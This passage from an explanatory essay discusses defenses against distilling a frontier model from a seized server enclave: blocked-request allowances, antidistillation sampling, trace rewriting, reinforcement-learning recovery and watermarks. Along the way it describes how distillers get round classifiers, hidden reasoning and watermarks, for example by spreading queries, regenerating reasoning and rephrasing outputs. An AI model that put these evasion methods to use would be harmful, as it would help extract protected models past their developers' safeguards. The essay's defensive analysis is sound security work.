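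A limit on blocked requests could change this considerably. In the earlier example, honest customers send each server about 43,200 exchanges a day, of which the classifiers would wrongly block up to 43 at Anthropic's error rate. The developer could allow 50 blocked requests with each day's query budget, have the enclave stop answering when it reaches the limit, and renew both allowances together. After a seizure, the host would get no renewals, so it would have at most 50 blocked attempts on each enclave, or 1,000 across 20. At OpenAI's success rate, it would get about two traces before using them up. By comparison, the lab that Anthropic caught probing Claude's safeguards sent over 12,000 requests.

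No published system appears to work this way, and the idea has drawbacks. It counts only the attempts that the classifiers detect. A malicious customer could also use up the allowance and cut off everyone else on the server, so the developer would need a separate allowance for each customer's key.

### Answers that include their own working

Many answers have to contain reasoning, no matter how well an enclave hides the reasoning trace. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, and a programmer may need an explanation of a change. Alibaba took advantage of this with its fixed instruction to Claude. The reasoning Claude wrote in response may differ from its hidden trace, but a student model can still learn from it.

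The serving code could limit the model to very short answers, but few customers would pay for a frontier model that did not explain itself. Short answers are also enough for some uses, such as grading a student's work, and long software tasks leave a record of actions even when the model explains nothing.

Refusing all queries on a subject is more practical when few customers need it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, consider Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity a sensible trade-off for this reason. They argue that this approach cannot protect general abilities, because a researcher and a distiller may ask for the same proof.

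### Antidistillation sampling

If customers must see some reasoning, the developer can try to make it less useful for training. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this while the teacher is writing. Before each token, it uses a stand-in student model to estimate how much each candidate would harm a model trained on it. It then adds that estimate to the teacher's ordinary score:

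adjusted score = ordinary score + *λ* × estimated harm

The developer sets the strength of the defense by choosing *λ*. Suppose the teacher could output either of two suitable words, "so" and "then", or a wrong number, "25".

| Candidate | Ordinary score | Estimated harm to a student | Adjusted score, *λ* = 1 | Adjusted score, *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "then" | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
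| "25" | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 |

The weaker setting changes the most likely choice from "so" to "then", which doesn't harm the customer. The stronger setting makes the wrong number the most likely choice, so the defense harms honest users as well as distillers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) add in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that settings strong enough to work often produce unnatural or incoherent text.

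Anthropic or OpenAI could apply such a defense only to suspicious accounts, but an enclave might have to apply it to everyone. The defense would also have to be running before the seizure, while honest customers were using the model.

### Rewriting the reasoning before it leaves

Trace rewriting avoids some of this damage because the teacher model finishes its response before a second model rewrites the reasoning. The rewrite keeps the final answer correct. In an enclave, both models would run in protected memory, and the host would receive only the rewritten version.

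*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from each reasoning trace and putting each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can still follow the argument, as they do when a textbook states a result before proving it. But a language model writes one token at a time, so a student model trained on these traces learns to state conclusions before it has worked them out.

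The short remarks matter because training makes its largest adjustments where the student is most surprised. The size of the adjustment signal for one token, squared, is

(sum of the squares of all the probabilities) + 1 − 2*p*

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If *p* is 0.9, the result is 0.82 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. If *p* is 0.2, it is 0.68 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.28, or 64 times as much. Students find "Hmm" and "Wait" hard to predict, so these words have a large influence on training although they carry little information. Ding and colleagues think that removing them therefore disrupts what the student learns.

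Rewriting the traces had a modest effect on a strong student. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17 percent on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.88 percent after training on the rewritten ones, a difference of about two problems out of 30. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without this training, scored 26.7 percent in the results that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled. If Ding's student started at about that level, the rewritten traces still gave it nearly three-quarters of the gain it got from the originals.

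Rewriting the traces also had little downside for customers. The rewriting model has only 1.5 billion parameters and adds about 4 percent to the computation of a large reasoning model. Most of the 31 survey respondents judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

Ma and colleagues obtained a much larger effect by instructing a language model to make the reasoning less useful for training. They tested many versions of the instruction on stand-in student models and kept the most effective ones. The best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, which is encouraging for a developer worried about governments with capable models.

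Both groups tested students that learned by imitation alone. A host could also discard the rewritten reasoning and have another model write new reasoning that leads to the same answer, as Wang's generator did for Fable's coding answers. Or it could train a small student on a sample and see whether the student improved. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese distillers already use sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures.

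### What happened when students kept training

Javaheri and colleagues point out that a serious distiller would probably follow imitation with reinforcement learning, a stage that earlier tests of these defenses left out.

The tests of antidistillation sampling used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, as the student. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The three strengths of the defense, or levels of poisoning, reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The table applies those reductions to a hypothetical teacher that would otherwise score 80 percent.

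| Poisoning | Teacher's score with the defense | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | Worse than an unpoisoned student | Almost level with an unpoisoned student |
| Mild | 56% | Worse | Almost level |
| High | 11% | Worse | Still worse |

At the low and mild levels, the students also finished ahead of one trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher, so they had benefited from the poisoned answers. The high level did lasting damage, but mainly because the teacher's answers had become so bad that they were of little use to anyone. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even the 10 percent loss.

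Imitation and reinforcement learning do different jobs, which helps explain the recovery. Imitation increases the range of problems that a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more reliable. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A student model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, so training has some correct attempts to reinforce. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts on average, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent. A defense that only makes the student unreliable may therefore do little lasting harm. To work, it has to prevent the student from learning how to find the solution at all.

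The researchers then tested summaries, the defense that commercial providers use. They had a weak model approximate the teacher's full reasoning from its summary and final answer. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, did worse after imitating the approximations than after imitating the real traces. After reinforcement learning, there was essentially no difference on two sets of competition mathematics, although training on the approximations sometimes made the student lose more of its ability in school mathematics.

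The result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the team could test only the approximations, because Google had already fixed the weakness that would have given them the full traces for comparison. The team told all three companies about the findings before publishing.

This suggests that an enclave returning good summaries may be almost as useful to a host as one returning full traces, provided the host has problems with checkable answers and the computing power for further training. A government that controls a large data center probably has both.

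### The defenders' reply, and what small students can show

OpenAI's November results are the best opposing evidence. OpenAI trained students on either exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries from programming and defensive security work. According to O'Shei, the students trained on exact traces still performed better after imitation and a small amount of reinforcement learning. Those subjects are also closer than competition mathematics to what a government might want from a seized model.

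The two results can both be right. The OpenAI comparison used light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have closed the gap. OpenAI's students learned from the summaries themselves, while Javaheri's student learned from longer approximations based on them. A summary may also keep most of what matters in a short math problem but omit many useful details of a long programming task.

The main weakness of the Oxford-led study is that its student models were small. The researchers lacked the computing power to apply reinforcement learning to students with more than three billion parameters. A government would probably start with a model hundreds of times larger and need it to learn things that a three-billion-parameter model could not attempt. The study also covers only mathematics, and the commercial models it used as teachers were not their makers' best. It did not test trace rewriting,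 so the large effect that Ma and colleagues found might survive further training.

Even so, the study shifts the burden of proof, because a defense tested only on students trained by imitation has not faced the training a capable host would use. Until someone repeats these tests with large students and long tasks, developers should treat hidden reasoning as a way to make distillation slower and more expensive, but should not rely on it to make unlimited queries to a seized model safe.

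Javaheri and colleagues think the most promising defenses would analyze groups of related queries. Providers find this difficult because distillers spread their queries across thousands of accounts. In a seized building, each enclave would receive a large part of the host's queries in one stream, and the serving code could stop answering if the stream looked like an effort to produce training data. But no provider appears to have a version that works in real time, and the host could mix in ordinary questions or divide each subject among its enclaves.

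### What a watermark could prove afterwards

A watermark is a hidden signal in the teacher's outputs that a student will pick up. It doesn't prevent distillation, but it lets the developer show later where the student got its training data.

When Ma and colleagues rewrite reasoning traces, they add watermarks that each link a trigger to a target. For instance, the rewritten traces might always follow one unusual phrase with the word "amber". The developer later gives a suspected student model the phrase and checks whether it writes "amber". If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of writing the target for each trigger, the chance of it matching three separate triggers by coincidence would be one in a billion. Ma and colleagues detected their watermarks with only a few queries and essentially no false alarms, and designed the watermarks to leave the student's accuracy intact.

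The developer would have to keep the trigger out of an enclave's serving code, because the host can read that code. The key server could send the trigger, encrypted, along with the key to the weights, and could give each site a different trigger. A watermark in a student would then identify the site as well as the model. Customers who audit the code would have to accept a secret instruction that affects the enclave's outputs, which a foreign ministry or a bank might find difficult.

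The host could try to remove the mark without knowing what it was. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases it, and a host might rewrite all of its training data anyway. Ma's watermarks depend more on meaning than on exact wording, so they may survive rephrasing better, but a host that discarded the original reasoning would probably remove the mark too.

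The developer also needs access to the student. It could test a model that the host's companies released publicly or sold through an API, but not one kept inside an intelligence agency, where a government might put a student trained on a seized model.

Proof of distillation may not deter a state. A government that has openly seized a data center has already accepted the blame, and a court is unlikely to make it delete a model. Accusations have not had much visible effect on companies either. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek and Moonshot both ran larger campaigns in the summer after Anthropic first accused them.

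A watermark would be more useful if the host had taken control quietly. The developer might then learn of the seizure from a student model that carried one site's mark, and could close the key server to that site and stop renewing its licenses. This would be too late to recover the data used to train that student, but it could keep the host from collecting more. Proof of the student's origin could also make it harder for the host's companies to sell it abroad, since foreign governments and customers could refuse to buy a model they knew came from a seized enclave.
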